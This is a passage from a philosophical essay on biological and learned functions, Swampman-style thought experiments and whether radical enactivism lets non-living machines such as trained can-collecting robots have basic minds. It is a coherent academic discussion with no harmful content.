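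Brandon Conley defends the copying requirement by appealing to derived functions. The brain's general capacity to select synapses evolved by natural selection, so the synapses it leaves in place can derive their functions from that capacity. Garson accepts that this assigns functions to the right synapses, but he sees no reason to derive them from the general capacity. A derived function may also be much vaguer than the function of carrying signals from the open eye if the capacity evolved only to fit the brain to its circumstances.

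Not every lasting change in the brain creates a new function, however. Under Hebb's rule, the connection between two neurons grows stronger when one frequently activates the other. Garson denies that this strengthening creates a new function on its own, because nothing has been selected over anything else. At most, it amplifies existing functions.

Harriet Fagerberg objects that the generalised theory lets one trait have conflicting functions. The brain's reward system may have evolved to pursue food and sex, and then acquired through learning the function of pursuing cocaine to the exclusion of both. In a later article, Garson accepts the conflict and replies that the traditional theory has conflicts too. For example, selection among individuals may favour sexual aggression in water striders while selection among groups disfavours it. His reply seems right, and for radical enactivists it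 means that a single system could have two conflicting targets, one from evolution and one from learning.

### Shea's task functions

Nicholas Shea also holds that functions can come from learning as well as evolution, but he doesn't bring the two under a single definition of selection. On his account, an outcome is one of a system's task functions if the system produces it robustly and the outcome has been stabilised. To produce an outcome robustly, a system must produce it in response to a range of inputs and under a range of relevant conditions. An outcome is stabilised if it has contributed to the evolutionary success of systems that produce it, or if it has contributed through learning to the system's disposition to produce it. An organism's outcome is also stabilised if it has helped the organism to persist.

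In an experiment on learning from feedback, a volunteer might earn points, which she can exchange for money, by pressing the F key when she sees one picture and the J key when she sees another. She tries different keys at first, then keeps pressing F at the first picture because this earns her points. Points have no evolved function, and on Shea's view we can explain why she now presses F without explaining why she finds points rewarding.

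Persistence is a different route to a function. An *E. coli* bacterium swims in a straight line until it detects a rising concentration of a harmful chemical, then tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. Tumbling has helped keep the bacterium alive, which is partly why it is still there to tumble. But staying alive also preserves everything else the bacterium does, so tumbling hasn't outlasted any rival. Shea restricts this route to organisms. Otherwise, it could give a function to leaking, for example, when a gas hose goes on leaking because the gas poisons everyone who comes to mend it.

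Deliberate design can also take the place of stabilisation, as a review of Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* points out. Herbert, the robot that collected soda cans, would then have had a task function from its first day of operation. But that function would have come from its builders' intentions, so appealing to design does little to explain how directedness arises where there was none before.

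### Hard rocks on a beach

Once copying is no longer required, many things seem to have the right kind of history for a function. Suppose some rocks on a beach are harder than others. The soft ones erode, and after a long time only the hard ones are left, because they resist the waves. Yet nobody would say that a hard rock has malfunctioned if it finally crumbles.

Garson replied that selection takes place within a population, whose members affect one another's chances of surviving, reproducing or persisting. Rocks scattered over a beach aren't a population in this sense, because each erodes at its own rate whatever happens to the others. Karen Neander then suggested the case of a pile of rocks that grind against one another in the surf, so that the hard ones help wear down the soft.

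To deal with the pile, Garson borrows a measure from John Matthewson: the number of pairs of members that affect each other, divided by the number of possible pairs. Ten rocks stacked in rows of four, three, two and one have 18 pairs of neighbours out of 45 possible pairs, which gives a score of 0.4. In a newborn rat, several motor neurons connect to each muscle fibre, but two weeks later only one still does. The connections to a single fibre score close to 1, because they compete for one place and the success of any connection means the failure of the rest. Garson suggests that we could either set a threshold for being a population, perhaps 0.5, or treat it as a matter of degree, in which case the rocks in the pile have functions to a very low degree.

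The score depends on what we count as the group. For the main neurons in one region of the hippocampus, Garson estimates a score of about 0.08, far below that of the rock pile. He is happy with this result because he thinks the relevant group is the small set of connections competing for one target, not the whole region. But the measure still fails, because every rock in a rock tumbler can strike every other, which makes the rocks highly interconnected. Garson now concedes that interconnection doesn't solve the problem.

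Peter Schulte suggested that the members of a population must compete with one another. When two hungry mice race for one pellet, the faster mouse helps itself and harms the slower one by the same act. A hard rock that grinds down a soft one gains nothing and wears itself away. Garson thinks this is nearly right, but he points out that an animal that fouls a pool while drinking from it also harms others by helping itself, without competing with them. He therefore revises the condition to require that members of a population be of the same type and help or hinder one another's chances by using common resources. Rocks in a tumbler share no resource, so their hardness has no function.

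Garson's revised definition excludes the rocks, but it may exclude too much. Richard Lewontin imagined two strains of bacteria that multiply at different rates in a test tube without affecting each other, and he regarded this as natural selection. On Garson's definition, whatever makes the faster strain faster has no function, even though its effects led it to be copied and spread. That is hard to reconcile with his claim that his theory preserves every function that the traditional theory recognises. It is also unclear what resource running, jumping and pulling a lever share when an animal learns by trial and error. Perhaps it is the animal's time, since it can't do all three at once, but time is a resource in a much looser sense than a pool of water is.

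In *Populations of Neurons and Rocks*, Roloff (2023) argues that nobody has given a notion of population that does what Garson needs, and defends Millikan's copying requirement instead. But that requirement also has counterexamples. Mark Bedau argued that clay crystals can undergo a form of natural selection. Kenneth Schaffner imagined a machine in which smooth ball bearings are more likely to fall into gaps, where the machine duplicates them. Smooth bearings come to outnumber rough ones, yet it seems wrong to say that their smoothness has a function. Requiring a shared resource does not always exclude such cases either, because if the machine had only a few gaps, the bearings would compete for them.

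Pierrick Bourrat would let the rocks have functions and treat them as an uninteresting case. Garson refuses, because he wants a definition that fits the way biologists talk, and they don't say that rocks malfunction. Radical enactivists have less reason to worry. A heart has a function without being directed at anything, so a rock would not have a basic mind even if its hardness had a function. Shea avoids the problem because his robustness condition requires responding to different inputs, which a rock doesn't do.

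### How recent must selection be?

Emus have small wings, inherited from ancestors that flew. Selection favoured those ancestors' wings for flight, but flight is no longer the function of an emu's wings. Other traits have gained new functions. Some biologists think that feathers first spread because they kept animals warm, and only later became useful for flight. If any past selection were enough to determine a trait's function, emus' wings would be for flying and feathers might be only for warmth.

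Godfrey-Smith and Paul Griffiths therefore hold that only recent selection counts, which is known as the modern history view. *Proper Function and Recent Selection* (Schwartz 1999) sets out both versions. For Godfrey-Smith, an effect of a trait is its function only if selection in the recent past favoured the trait for that effect. Griffiths requires a period long enough for a useless trait to have degenerated at the expected rate of mutation. If mutations happened to be rarer than expected, the trait still has its function as long as selection would have preserved it had the expected mutations occurred. In both versions, the relevant selection usually maintains an existing trait by weeding out worse variants.

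Schwartz objects that there may be no worse variants for selection to eliminate. Selection requires heritable differences, and it tends to remove them from the traits that matter most to fitness. In one study of fruit flies, Stearns and Kawecki introduced random genetic changes and found less variation in the traits that were more important to fitness. Worse variants may also die out for reasons unrelated to the function in question. Researchers who bred mice without the gene *Syk* expected defects in the immune system, but most of the mice died before or just after birth, apparently because the gene is also needed for blood vessels to develop. Selection may therefore maintain *Syk* for its role in the embryo rather than in the immune system.

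The same could be true of the heart. Biologists know that hearts pump and that animals die when they stop, but they rarely know whether selection has recently eliminated animals whose hearts pumped less well. Schwartz argues that if the modern history view were right, they could almost never be confident that an organ was a heart. Godfrey-Smith had accepted this kind of risk as a consequence of treating functions as explanations. Schwartz proposes to avoid it by dropping the requirement that selection be recent. On his account, a trait has a function if selection favoured it for some effect at any time in the past and that effect has recently contributed to survival and reproduction. Hearts therefore have the function of pumping, while emus' wings still lack the function of flight because emus no longer fly.

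This account seems better, since it handles the cases that motivated the modern history view without requiring evidence that biologists rarely have. It also lets a trait keep its function after selection on it ends, as long as the trait remains useful. The difference could matter a lot for learned responses, which may stay fixed long after the feedback that shaped them has stopped. But neither Griffiths's measure, which relies on mutation rates, nor Schwartz's test of survival and reproduction defines what counts as recent for a response that an animal learned last week.

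### A checklist of conditions

All these authors agree that a thing's effects must help explain why it is there. The table shows what else they require. "Not stated" means that an author's definition omits the condition, even if the author's examples satisfy it.

| Author | Variation | Feedback on effects | Copying or retention | Population | Recency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wright | Not stated | Yes | Neither | Not stated | Not stated |
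| Millikan | Not stated | Yes | Copying, except for derived functions | Not stated | Not stated |
| Dretske, on learning | Not stated | Yes, through conditioning | Retention | Not stated | Not stated |
| Garson | Yes | Yes | Either | Yes, with common resources | Not stated |
| Shea | Not stated | Yes, unless design replaces it | Either, or an organism's persistence | Not stated | Not stated |
| Godfrey-Smith, modern history view | Yes | Yes | Copying | Not stated | Recent selection |
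| Griffiths, modern history view | Expected variation is enough | Yes | Copying | Not stated | Recent selection, actual or expected |
| Schwartz | Yes, at some time | Yes | Copying | Not stated | Recent usefulness |

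## Functions without a history

Even Schwartz, who requires a trait to be useful now, requires past selection. Other philosophers think a heart is for pumping because of what it does, or could do, for the body it is now in. If a theory of this kind could also explain directedness, a machine might have a basic mind whatever its past.

### Three accounts of one heart

In *Functional analysis*, Robert Cummins (1975) argues that a thing's function explains how the larger system containing it can do what it does, not why the thing exists. For example, an assembly line can turn out a product because each worker completes one task and the line combines the tasks in the right way. A worker's function is the task that we cite in this explanation. In general, Cummins holds roughly that an item's function in a system is to do F, relative to an analysis of the system's capacity to do G, if the item can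 do F in that system and the analysis correctly explains the capacity for G partly by citing the item's capacity for F.

The usual analysis of the circulatory system explains how it carries food, oxygen and waste, and relative to that analysis the heart's function is to pump. But we could also analyse the system's capacity to make a throbbing noise, and cite the heart's beat as part of the explanation. Cummins replies that this analysis has little point, because functional analysis is most useful when simple capacities combine in a complex way to produce a sophisticated capacity of a different kind, and here several noises just combine into another noise. He accepts that this makes talk of functions a matter of degree.

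Millikan calls these Cummins functions and treats them as a second notion that seems useful in biology, alongside her own. But they don't allow for the possibility of failure, which radical enactivists need. By definition, an item must be capable of performing its Cummins function, so a heart too diseased to pump no longer has the function of pumping, and we can't say it is failing.

In *Functions*, John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter (1987) propose that something has a biological function when it gives its owner a propensity that makes survival more likely. Just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking, a heart can have a function because of what it would do in the right circumstances. On their account, the first heart that pumped blood usefully already had the function of pumping, whereas on an etiological account it had none until selection had favoured it. Mitchell objects in *Function,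 Fitness and Disposition* that their account fails to address the problem of explanation that led philosophers to develop etiological theories.

A trait that helps in one environment may be lethal in another, so Bigelow and Pargetter define functions relative to a creature's natural habitat. This still allows too many functions because, as Peter McLaughlin pointed out, almost any effect would help a creature survive in some possible situation within its habitat. A heart's thumping might reveal a disease to a doctor, for example, so thumping would be one of the heart's functions. The account also has trouble with a heart that can't pump, since such a heart gives its owner no useful propensity even in ideal surroundings.

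Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, want a function to explain both why a trait is there and what it contributes now. They begin with systems that keep themselves going. A candle flame keeps the temperature high enough for combustion, vaporises wax and draws in oxygen, so it maintains the chemical reactions that produce it. But its components all contribute in the same way, by producing the flame, and for this reason Mossio and colleagues deny that they have functions. Organisms produce different structures that contribute in different ways. A trait has a function in a system, on this account, if and only if:

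1. the trait contributes to maintaining the system's organisation,
2. that organisation helps to produce and maintain the trait, and
3. the system produces various structures that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

A heart pumps blood, which carries nutrients to the rest of the body, and the body builds and sustains the heart. The body also needs oxygen but doesn't produce it, so Mossio and colleagues call oxygen useful rather than functional. They define functions for types of trait in classes of systems that share an organisation, so they can say that a diseased heart malfunctions, because the body still maintains it but it no longer contributes what hearts contribute in bodies of that kind.

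Reproductive organs are harder to explain, since they do little to maintain the animal that has them. Mossio and colleagues suggest that these organs help maintain a larger system made up of successive generations, and return to the problem in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (2011). A system that spans generations necessarily has a past, so the contrast with etiological accounts is much smaller here.

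### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined particles colliding by accident and forming an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, known as Swampman, talks and jokes like Davidson, whose friends notice no difference. But Swampman has no ancestors or childhood, and nobody copied him from Davidson. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson raised the case as a possible objection to his own theory of content, which depended on history but not on functions. Christopher Boorse had already used a population of accidental rabbits against Wright's theory. Bigelow and Pargetter imagine a world just like ours that came into existence by chance five minutes ago, and it seems to them that its creatures' organs would have functions.

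Swampman's heart pumps blood from the first second. On an etiological account it has no function, because no earlier heart explains why it is there. On Cummins's account it immediately has the function of pumping, because it can pump. Bigelow and Pargetter's account gives the same answer if we can identify the heart's natural habitat. By an organ's natural habitat they mean a healthy body of the kind usual for the species, and if a species is a line of descent, Swampman doesn't belong to one. We would have to use the natural habitat of Davidson's heart instead, on the grounds that Swampman and Davidson are alike.

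On the organisational account, Swampman's heart may have no function at first. It helps maintain his body, but his body didn't produce it. If the second condition requires production as well as maintenance, the heart is like oxygen, useful but without a function. It gains a function as Swampman's body renews its proteins and repairs its tissue. The organisational account therefore needs a little history, but only the system's own, and that history need not involve selection.

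These verdicts concern Swampman's organs, and his mind needs separate treatment. According to teleosemantics, his inner states are neither true nor false when he first sees a wasp. Mark Bauer, who builds a theory of content on Cummins functions, would disagree. On his view, roughly, a state represents a wasp if one part of the system is disposed to produce that state when a wasp is present and another is disposed to respond to that state adaptively. Swampman has both dispositions from the start.

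Defenders of history can accept that Swampman lacks content and try to make this less surprising. Dretske imagined that a storm in a junkyard assembles a replica of his old car, identical except that the needle of its "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the amount of fuel. Dretske thinks the gauge isn't failing to do anything, because nobody designed it to measure anything, even though we are tempted to call it broken. Complex things that appear designed ordinarily have a history of design or selection, so our intuitions about exceptions may be unreliable. Everybody also agrees that some of Swampman's states differ from Davidson's, since he can't remember Davidson's childhood and the woman he thinks is his wife isn't.

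Millikan and Neander argue that such intuitions are irrelevant. On their view, a theory of content is meant to identify what content is, as chemists discovered what water is. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but had different molecules would not be water, and Swampman might likewise seem to have thoughts without having any. Jerry Fodor replies that science should classify things by their causal powers, which Swampman's states share with Davidson's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that classifying by causal powers would separate many dialysis patients' kidneys from healthy ones, and that biology already has historical categories, such as species and offspring. This is a good defence of historical categories in general, but whether directedness is one of them depends on whether theories that don't appeal to history can explain directedness and error equally well.

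### What a radical enactivist must accept

Suppose the accident produces a frog instead of a philosopher. The swamp frog snaps at a fly and swallows it, but no earlier snaps explain why it has the circuit that made it snap. If a snap gets its target from selection history, this snap has no target.

This result is more drastic for radical enactivists than for defenders of teleosemantics. Millikan could deny that the swamp frog's signal is true or false and still allow it some simpler kind of directedness. Radical enactivists already understand directedness in this simpler way, so they can allow the frog only a tendency to snap. Swampman's speech would also lack content at first, because on their view content depends on social practices, which only creatures with basic minds can join.

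Learning makes the result easier to accept. In the forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Abram Demski suggests that Swampman's thoughts may be meaningless when he appears but soon acquire a history, as his brain adjusts them to what he sees. Radical enactivists who accept Dretske's or Garson's account of learning can make a similar claim about his movements. If Swampman reaches for a cup in several ways and keeps the way that works, his reaching then has a target. An unlearned response such as blinking would take longer to acquire a target, and might never do so. Shea's rule for organisms would help with unlearned responses, because the flies that the swamp frog has already eaten partly explain why it is still alive to snap again.

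Radical enactivists can also say that their theory is about actual animals and that swamp frogs don't matter. But they can't dismiss trained machines in the same way, since these exist. If directedness is a historical kind, we have to find out whether the machines have the right history to belong to it.

### The dilemma of ahistorical teleosemantics

Radical enactivists could avoid the swamp frog by explaining directedness with present functions. Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, argues that theories that explain content this way either make it too fragile or depend on history after all. He concentrates on two of them. Timothy Schroeder holds that things get functions from processes that regulate them, so a state of a toad's brain represents prey if something regulates the state to correspond to the presence of prey. Bence Nanay holds that a state that directly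 guides action represents a feature of the world if carrying information about that feature would contribute to the animal's fitness.

The argument runs as follows:

1. Both theories require part of the brain to have a certain disposition. For Schroeder, some system must be disposed to change a state that doesn't match the world. For Nanay, some system must be disposed to increase the animal's fitness when a state carries the right information.
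2. A thing has a disposition if anything with the same relevant properties would produce the effect under standard conditions.
3. The animal's actual body and surroundings either count among the relevant properties or do not. If they do not, standard conditions determine what body and surroundings we should imagine.
4. If they do count, animals lose content too easily.
5. If standard conditions determine them, those conditions are ones in which everything works as designed, and design is a matter of history, plausibly of selection.
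6. Content is therefore either too fragile or dependent on history.

Whether something has a disposition depends on which conditions count as standard and which properties count as relevant. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film won't dissolve in water, but it is still soluble, because standard conditions don't include the film. A knight in armour, however, is less vulnerable, so the armour counts among the relevant properties.

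Hundertmark supports the fourth step with cases in which an animal's circumstances are bad but its mind seems intact. A blindfold prevents the visual system from correcting its states, but people in complete darkness can have visual imagery. An animal in a sheltered breeding programme may be unable to do anything that affects its fitness, but it still acts. These cases are convincing and don't depend on the idea of content. A radical enactivist who said a frog is directed at flies because it is now disposed to catch them would have to explain why a frog with an injured tongue is still directed at them.

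The fifth step is weaker. Hundertmark accepts Sungho Choi's point that the disposition in question helps determine which conditions count as standard. Aluminium is superconductive because of how it behaves at about −272°C, but water isn't fragile just because it would break when struck at that temperature. We don't need the history of aluminium to see this. Similarly, the standard conditions for the disposition to correct visual states might be open eyes and good light. But almost any tissue would do almost anything in sufficiently helpful surroundings, so we need a reason to treat some surroundings as normal. Hundertmark thinks design is the most plausible reason, and challenges his opponents to find another.

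On the organisational account, the normal surroundings for an eye could be those of a body that maintains itself partly by sight. This appeals to a type of organisation, not to the state of one injured animal. Hundertmark considers a move to types the most promising solution, but doubts that it escapes problems like Swampman. It also raises the question of how to decide which type an individual belongs to. His argument therefore shows that theories without history still have something important to explain, but not that they can't explain it.

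### Goals that rest on habits

In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama extend the organisational account from organs to behaviour. Performing a habit strengthens the nerves and muscles that support it. A single habit is more like a parasite than a subject, but many habits depend on one another, and together they can form a network that maintains itself through the animal's activity. An action can then be good or bad for the network, whether or not selection ever favoured that action.

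Some theorists identify goals with attractors, the states towards which a system tends to settle. Barandiaran and Rama think this is too simple, because if every end state were a goal, nothing could fail and the ultimate goal of any living thing would be to die. They treat a goal as a tension between the agent's present situation and one that would satisfy it. To count as goal-directed, behaviour must start in relation to a goal, and the agent must be able to compensate for disturbances or try another method. The outcome must also affect what the agent does next, so that it turns to something else after success and, after failure, tries again, adjusts what it is doing, or switches to another goal.

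Barandiaran and Rama apply this to a well-known mistake by infants aged 8 to 12 months. An experimenter hides a toy in place A at least three times, and the infant finds it each time. The experimenter then hides it in place B while the infant watches. A few seconds later, the infant reaches for A again. They explain the mistake as a conflict between patterns of movement. Memory of the earlier reaches draws the infant towards A, while the more recent sight of the toy draws the infant towards B. Infants tend to look more at the people around them straight after a failed search, and they start searching in B after some further trials. This suggests that the reach for A failed by a standard set by the infant's own activity.

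The explanation gives radical enactivists a kind of error that requires neither selection nor truth. But it requires more of the frog than teleosemiotics does. If a frog kept snapping at pellets in the same way whatever happened, Barandiaran and Rama would call this blind repetition and deny that the frog had a goal. Hundertmark's dilemma also seems to apply because, on their account, whether behaviour is goal-directed depends largely on what the agent would do if things went differently, which in turn depends on its body and surroundings. Their best answer is probably that the network of habits determines which surroundings are normal, because each habit relies on particular conditions.

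Swampman would have Davidson's goals as soon as he began to act. His nerves and muscles would support Davidson's habits, even though he lacks the past activity that normally strengthens them.

### Two identical networks

A neural network is a computing system made of simple connected units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly the units affect one another. Suppose engineers train a network to steer a robot that collects soda cans, repeatedly changing the weights in response to the robot's mistakes. Elsewhere, a faulty memory chip happens to fill with the same numbers, and somebody unknowingly installs it in an identical robot. The two robots collect cans equally well and make the same mistakes, and nobody could tell the networks apart by their weights.

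Historical accounts distinguish the trained network from the chance network, provided that training is the right kind of history. The trained network has its weights because of what earlier versions did, whereas the chance network's weights are not there because of their effects. A radical enactivist who accepts training as selection should therefore say that cans are the target of the trained robot's movements but not of the other robot's.

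This verdict depends on the second network having arisen by accident. If engineers had generated billions of random networks and kept the one that collected cans, its weights would be there because of what they did. If somebody copied the trained network onto a third robot, then under Millikan's definition the copy would inherit the original's functions, although no one had trained that robot. A copied network could therefore have a function that an identical network produced by chance would lack.

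Demski distinguishes things that a past process optimised from things whose present structure makes them look optimised. A trained language model meets the historical standard, whereas Swampman at first meets only the structural one. Demski finds both standards reasonable, but notes that the structural one would give meaning to "1+1=2" if drifting gas happened to form those symbols. James Diacoumis replies that Swampman has one mechanism that produces signals and another that uses them, and that the gas does not. The chance network could meet this requirement as well as the trained one does, so we can deny that the gas's symbols have meaning without denying that the network's do.

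But mistakes are harder to explain without history. Suppose that both robots sometimes pick up a small red torch. If training changed the weights in favour of collecting cans, we have some reason to say that the trained robot has made a mistake. We could just as well say that the chance robot collects small red cylinders and has succeeded. Cummins's account doesn't help, because we can analyse the robot's capacity to collect cans or its capacity to collect small red cylinders, and the two networks have the same functions relative to the same analysis. The frog and the pellet raise the same problem, which is the best reason for thinking that history matters even when it makes no difference to present behaviour.

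The organisational account treats the two robots alike. Its test is whether a robot maintains itself, and ordinarily neither does. The weights stay in memory whether or not the robot finds any cans, and people charge its battery and replace its worn parts. Barandiaran and Rama say that designers and users normally give artefacts their goals, and that a robot which halts after finishing a task may be indifferent to whether it succeeded. Mossio and colleagues know of no non-living system that meets their conditions but leave open whether there could be one. If the robots produced and repaired their own parts, and needed the network's steering to do so, both networks might have functions. Training would matter only as a way of producing the right organisation.

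Swampman's brain starts changing as soon as he looks around, but a chance network with fixed weights would never acquire a history by learning. It could acquire one through selection if its owners ran several robots, had room to keep only a few, and scrapped those that collected too few cans. The chance robot would then remain because of what its network did, and on Garson's account that could give its steering a function. The robot would have gained a target without any change in its weights or behaviour. Etiological theorists already accept something similar about mutations. A new gene has no function in the first animal that carries it, but its copies may acquire one through selection while the gene's effects remain the same.

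## Whether radical enactivism is neutral about life

A robot that gains a target because its owners scrapped its rivals need not be alive. It seems to follow that radical enactivists should accept that a machine could have a basic mind. Other enactivists think this would be a serious mistake, and Hutto and Myin do not say clearly whether they accept it. Part of the difficulty is that being neutral about life could mean any of three things:

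1. The definition of a basic mind does not mention life.
2. The explanation of why basic minds are directed at things does not require them to be alive.
3. Some non-living things have basic minds, or people could build some that do.

Powered flight shows how these claims differ. A definition of flight need not mention muscles, and the physics of lift also applies to things without them. But until people built light enough engines, every powered flier was an animal. Someone could likewise accept that neither the definition nor the explanation of basic minds involves life, and still doubt that any machine has a basic mind. Someone could also accept the definition but argue that only living things can satisfy it, which is roughly what autopoietic enactivists believe.

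### The argument from selection

The case for neutrality rests on three premises that radical enactivists seem to hold:

1. If a thing's responses have ur-intentionality, the thing has a basic mind.
2. A response has ur-intentionality if it has the right kind of selection history.
3. A response can have that kind of history without belonging to something that metabolises or produces itself.
4. So a thing could have a basic mind without being alive.

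The argument is valid, but it would not show that any existing machine has the right history.

The premise about metabolism looks the safest. Neither Millikan's definition of a proper function nor Garson's broader one mentions metabolism. Viruses evolve by natural selection although they have no metabolism of their own, and many biologists don't count them as alive. Hutto told Mölder (2022), in the interview *A Synthetic, Frankenstein Philosopher Using Analytic Tools to Test Possibilities*, that he had just learned that viruses are not living things and found this useful for "adjusting the scope of my arguments". The remark suggests that he thought life mattered to the scope of his theory. He didn't say whether he would now exclude viruses or stop relying on life.

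The premise about selection history is more doubtful. Hutto and Myin say in *Evolving Enactivism* that past attunements between organisms and their environments "normatively fix what is intentionally targeted" (quoted in Yaryhina 2023, *Uncovering Double Standards*). This could mean that the right history is enough to make a response directed at something, or only that history determines which target a response has if it has one. The argument for neutrality needs the first, stronger claim. An autopoietic enactivist could accept the second and still hold that a frog must be alive to be directed at anything, with selection determining only whether it is directed at flies or at pellets.

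### Organisms, insects and robots

Hutto and Myin nearly always write about organisms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes two main theses to them. The Embodiment Thesis identifies basic cognition with patterns of interaction between organisms and their environments. The Developmental-Explanatory Thesis explains these interactions by the organism's earlier interactions and its present surroundings. Hutto and Myin also describe basic responses as driven by an organism's interests. In the interview with Mölder, Hutto said that radical enactivism could meet Thompson's two criteria for an enactivist theory. One criterion is that the theory should root the mind in biological autonomy, the capacity of living things to generate and maintain themselves.

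But Hutto and Myin may talk about organisms only because organisms are what they want to explain, just as a textbook on the heart may mention animals on every page without implying that an artificial heart can't pump. The Internet Encyclopedia's section on radical enactivism is compatible with this reading. It appeals to selection "when it comes to understanding biological cognition", which leaves room for other kinds of cognition without asserting that they exist. According to the same section, radical enactivists don't assume that basic cognition involves sense-making. Other enactivists use this term for an organism's regulation of itself and its surroundings according to what matters to its survival, and it is the main reason they give for tying mind to life. Yet the article also says that enactivists of every kind look to living systems to understand minds.

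The best evidence that radical enactivism is neutral about life is a passage about robots in *Radicalizing Enactivism*. Froese (2014), who reviewed the book from the standpoint of autopoietic enactivism, says that Hutto and Myin discuss behaviour-based robots and insects almost interchangeably there. He takes this to mean that simple mechanical systems can meet their standard for basic minds.

This reading creates a problem for Hutto and Myin's own theory. Herbert, the robot that collected soda cans, had no selection history, so if it had a basic mind, selection is not what makes a basic mind directed at things. It seems more charitable to read the passage as a point about mechanism. Crickets and robots both show that a body can steer itself well without an inner map, whether or not the robots have minds. On that reading, the passage doesn't show that Hutto and Myin believe in robot minds.

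Other philosophers also disagree about how closely the theory is tied to living things. *Living systems*, a comparison of two theories of life and cognition, sets Hutto and Myin's view aside, calling it enactivist only because it emphasises how organisms and environments interact. But Schlicht and Starzak (2019) say that radical enactivists accept that single cells have cognitive capacities. Even if being alive is enough for a basic mind, it may not be necessary.

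Hutto and Myin's definition of a basic mind does not require life, unless we count the word "organism" in the Embodiment Thesis as part of that definition. They base their explanation on selection and do not mention metabolism, but they refer to interests without defining them. They take no position on whether a non-living thing has, or could have, a basic mind.

### What a living thing does for itself

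Autopoietic enactivists deny that selection is enough, and they argue from the example of a single cell. A cell takes in nutrients and turns them into enzymes and a membrane. The enzymes drive the cell's chemical reactions and the membrane holds them together, so the reactions produce what sustains them. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela named this self-production autopoiesis in the 1970s. Mossio and colleagues use a similar loop to define functions, but autopoietic enactivists use it mainly to explain what makes something an individual. According to the Internet Encyclopedia, they hold that a living individual is a network of processes that enable one another. Sunlight helps keep a plant alive but isn't part of its network, because nothing in the plant produces sunlight. An individual's boundary can move, though. Some insects and spiders breathe underwater by trapping air bubbles in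 their abdominal hair, and the bubbles then become part of the network.

Self-production provides only an all-or-nothing standard, since a cell either keeps producing itself or stops, whereas adaptivity allows for better and worse. Thompson defines adaptivity as an autonomous system's capacity to regulate itself in relation to conditions that it registers as viable or unviable, or as improving or deteriorating. A bacterium is adaptive in this sense if it swims towards a richer source of sugar before it runs short. The bacterium also makes the sugar count as food, because sucrose has the same chemical properties everywhere but is a nutrient only where something can metabolise it.

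Precariousness means that none of this lasts by itself. A rock that does nothing is still a rock, whereas a cell that does nothing falls apart. Froese regards this mortality as the original source of an organism's concern for what happens around it. The resulting argument for tying mind to life runs roughly as follows:

1. A thing is directed at its surroundings only if they matter to it.
2. They matter to it only if it has to keep itself in existence and they can help or hinder it.
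3. Only a precarious, self-producing thing has to keep itself in existence in this way.
4. So only precarious, self-producing things have basic minds.

If this is right, no selection history could give an ordinary robot a basic mind. Froese says that it doesn't matter how intelligent the robot's behaviour appears, or whether artificial evolution produced it. He restricts basic minds to living beings. Thompson is more permissive, saying that all living organisms are autonomous and adaptive, and that perhaps some artificial agent or robot will be too one day. His view therefore rules out present robots because of how they are organised, and would not rule out a future robot for being artificial.

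Even people who accept the biology disagree about whether self-production makes things matter to a living system. Maturana, who helped to invent the idea of autopoiesis, denied that it does. In a passage that Yaryhina quotes, he says that norms belong to the commentary of an observer who has a view about what ought to happen to a cell, not to the cell's molecular dynamics. The Internet Encyclopedia describes a related dilemma about sense-making. If "the sugar matters to the bacterium" means only that the bacterium regulates itself in ways that keep it alive, the claim is plausible but does little to show that the bacterium has a mind. If it means that the bacterium cares about the sugar, it would be much stronger support for a mind, but it is hard to believe.

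Language models create another difficulty for the link between sense-making and life. *Sense-Making Reconsidered* reports that theorists of embodied cognition long thought linguistic competence like that of these models was impossible without a living being's perspective. Now that language models have it, these theorists must either accept that a system without a biological body can make sense of things, or concede that linguistic competence doesn't require sense-making. Autopoietic enactivists can take the second option and keep their argument about basic minds, which concerns directedness and not linguistic skill. But then they can't treat fluent language as evidence of a basic mind.

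### Does radical enactivism keep functionalism?

Functionalists define a mental state by the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. On this view, a silicon frog would have a frog's mental states if its states played the same roles. Froese complains that Hutto and Myin reject representation but keep functionalism, and argues that precariousness rules functionalism out. He quotes Ezequiel Di Paolo, who says that precariousness is the impermanence of all the positive properties a functional description could capture, and not itself one of them. A functional description specifies what a system does while it works, but leaves out that the system's material will break down unless the system keeps renewing it.

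Froese's charge of functionalism is only partly right. Hutto and Myin's theory resembles functionalism because it doesn't require any particular material. But functionalists usually identify a state's role with what it does now, and this isn't enough for Hutto and Myin. The swamp frog, which comes into existence by accident, has the same states in the same present roles as an ordinary frog, yet on a selection theory its snap has no target. Some functionalists include a state's history in its role, and Froese's charge fits that version. But it doesn't commit Hutto and Myin to the claim that a perfect functional copy of a frog would have a frog's mind.

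Precariousness is also a weaker reason to exclude machines than Froese suggests. A computer that simulates a dying cell is in no danger itself, so the simulation isn't precarious in the relevant sense. Froese adds that it is unclear whether a computer could in principle compute the circular organisation of a living cell. But both points apply only to simulations. A machine that had to rebuild its own failing parts would be precarious whether or not anyone could simulate it.

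### Past selection and present responses

Froese also objects that past selection can't explain how an organism responds to anything now, because only its present processes can explain that. Following Varela, he distinguishes functional accounts, such as appeals to natural selection, from operational accounts, which describe how a system works. He thinks Hutto and Myin offer a functional account where they need an operational one.

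They can reply that they use selection only to explain why frogs have the response and what counts as its failure, not how a particular snap works. A thing can also have some of its present properties because of its past. A hollow in wet sand is a footprint only if a foot made it, although the way it fills with water depends entirely on its present shape. Similarly, a snap could have a target because of its history. Froese would need to show that being directed at something depends on present features, like the way the hollow fills, rather than on history, like being a footprint, and pointing out that selection isn't a mechanism doesn't show this.

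Froese has a stronger complaint, which is that Hutto and Myin don't explain what makes something an individual agent. They propose an Equal Partner Principle, on which the brain's contribution to basic mental activity has no priority over the environment's. Froese objects that this erases the difference between a creature and its surroundings. Each of us sees our surroundings from where our own body is, whereas the surroundings have no view of us, and a theory should explain this difference. His own explanation is that the living body actively produces itself and so creates an individual with a world to deal with.

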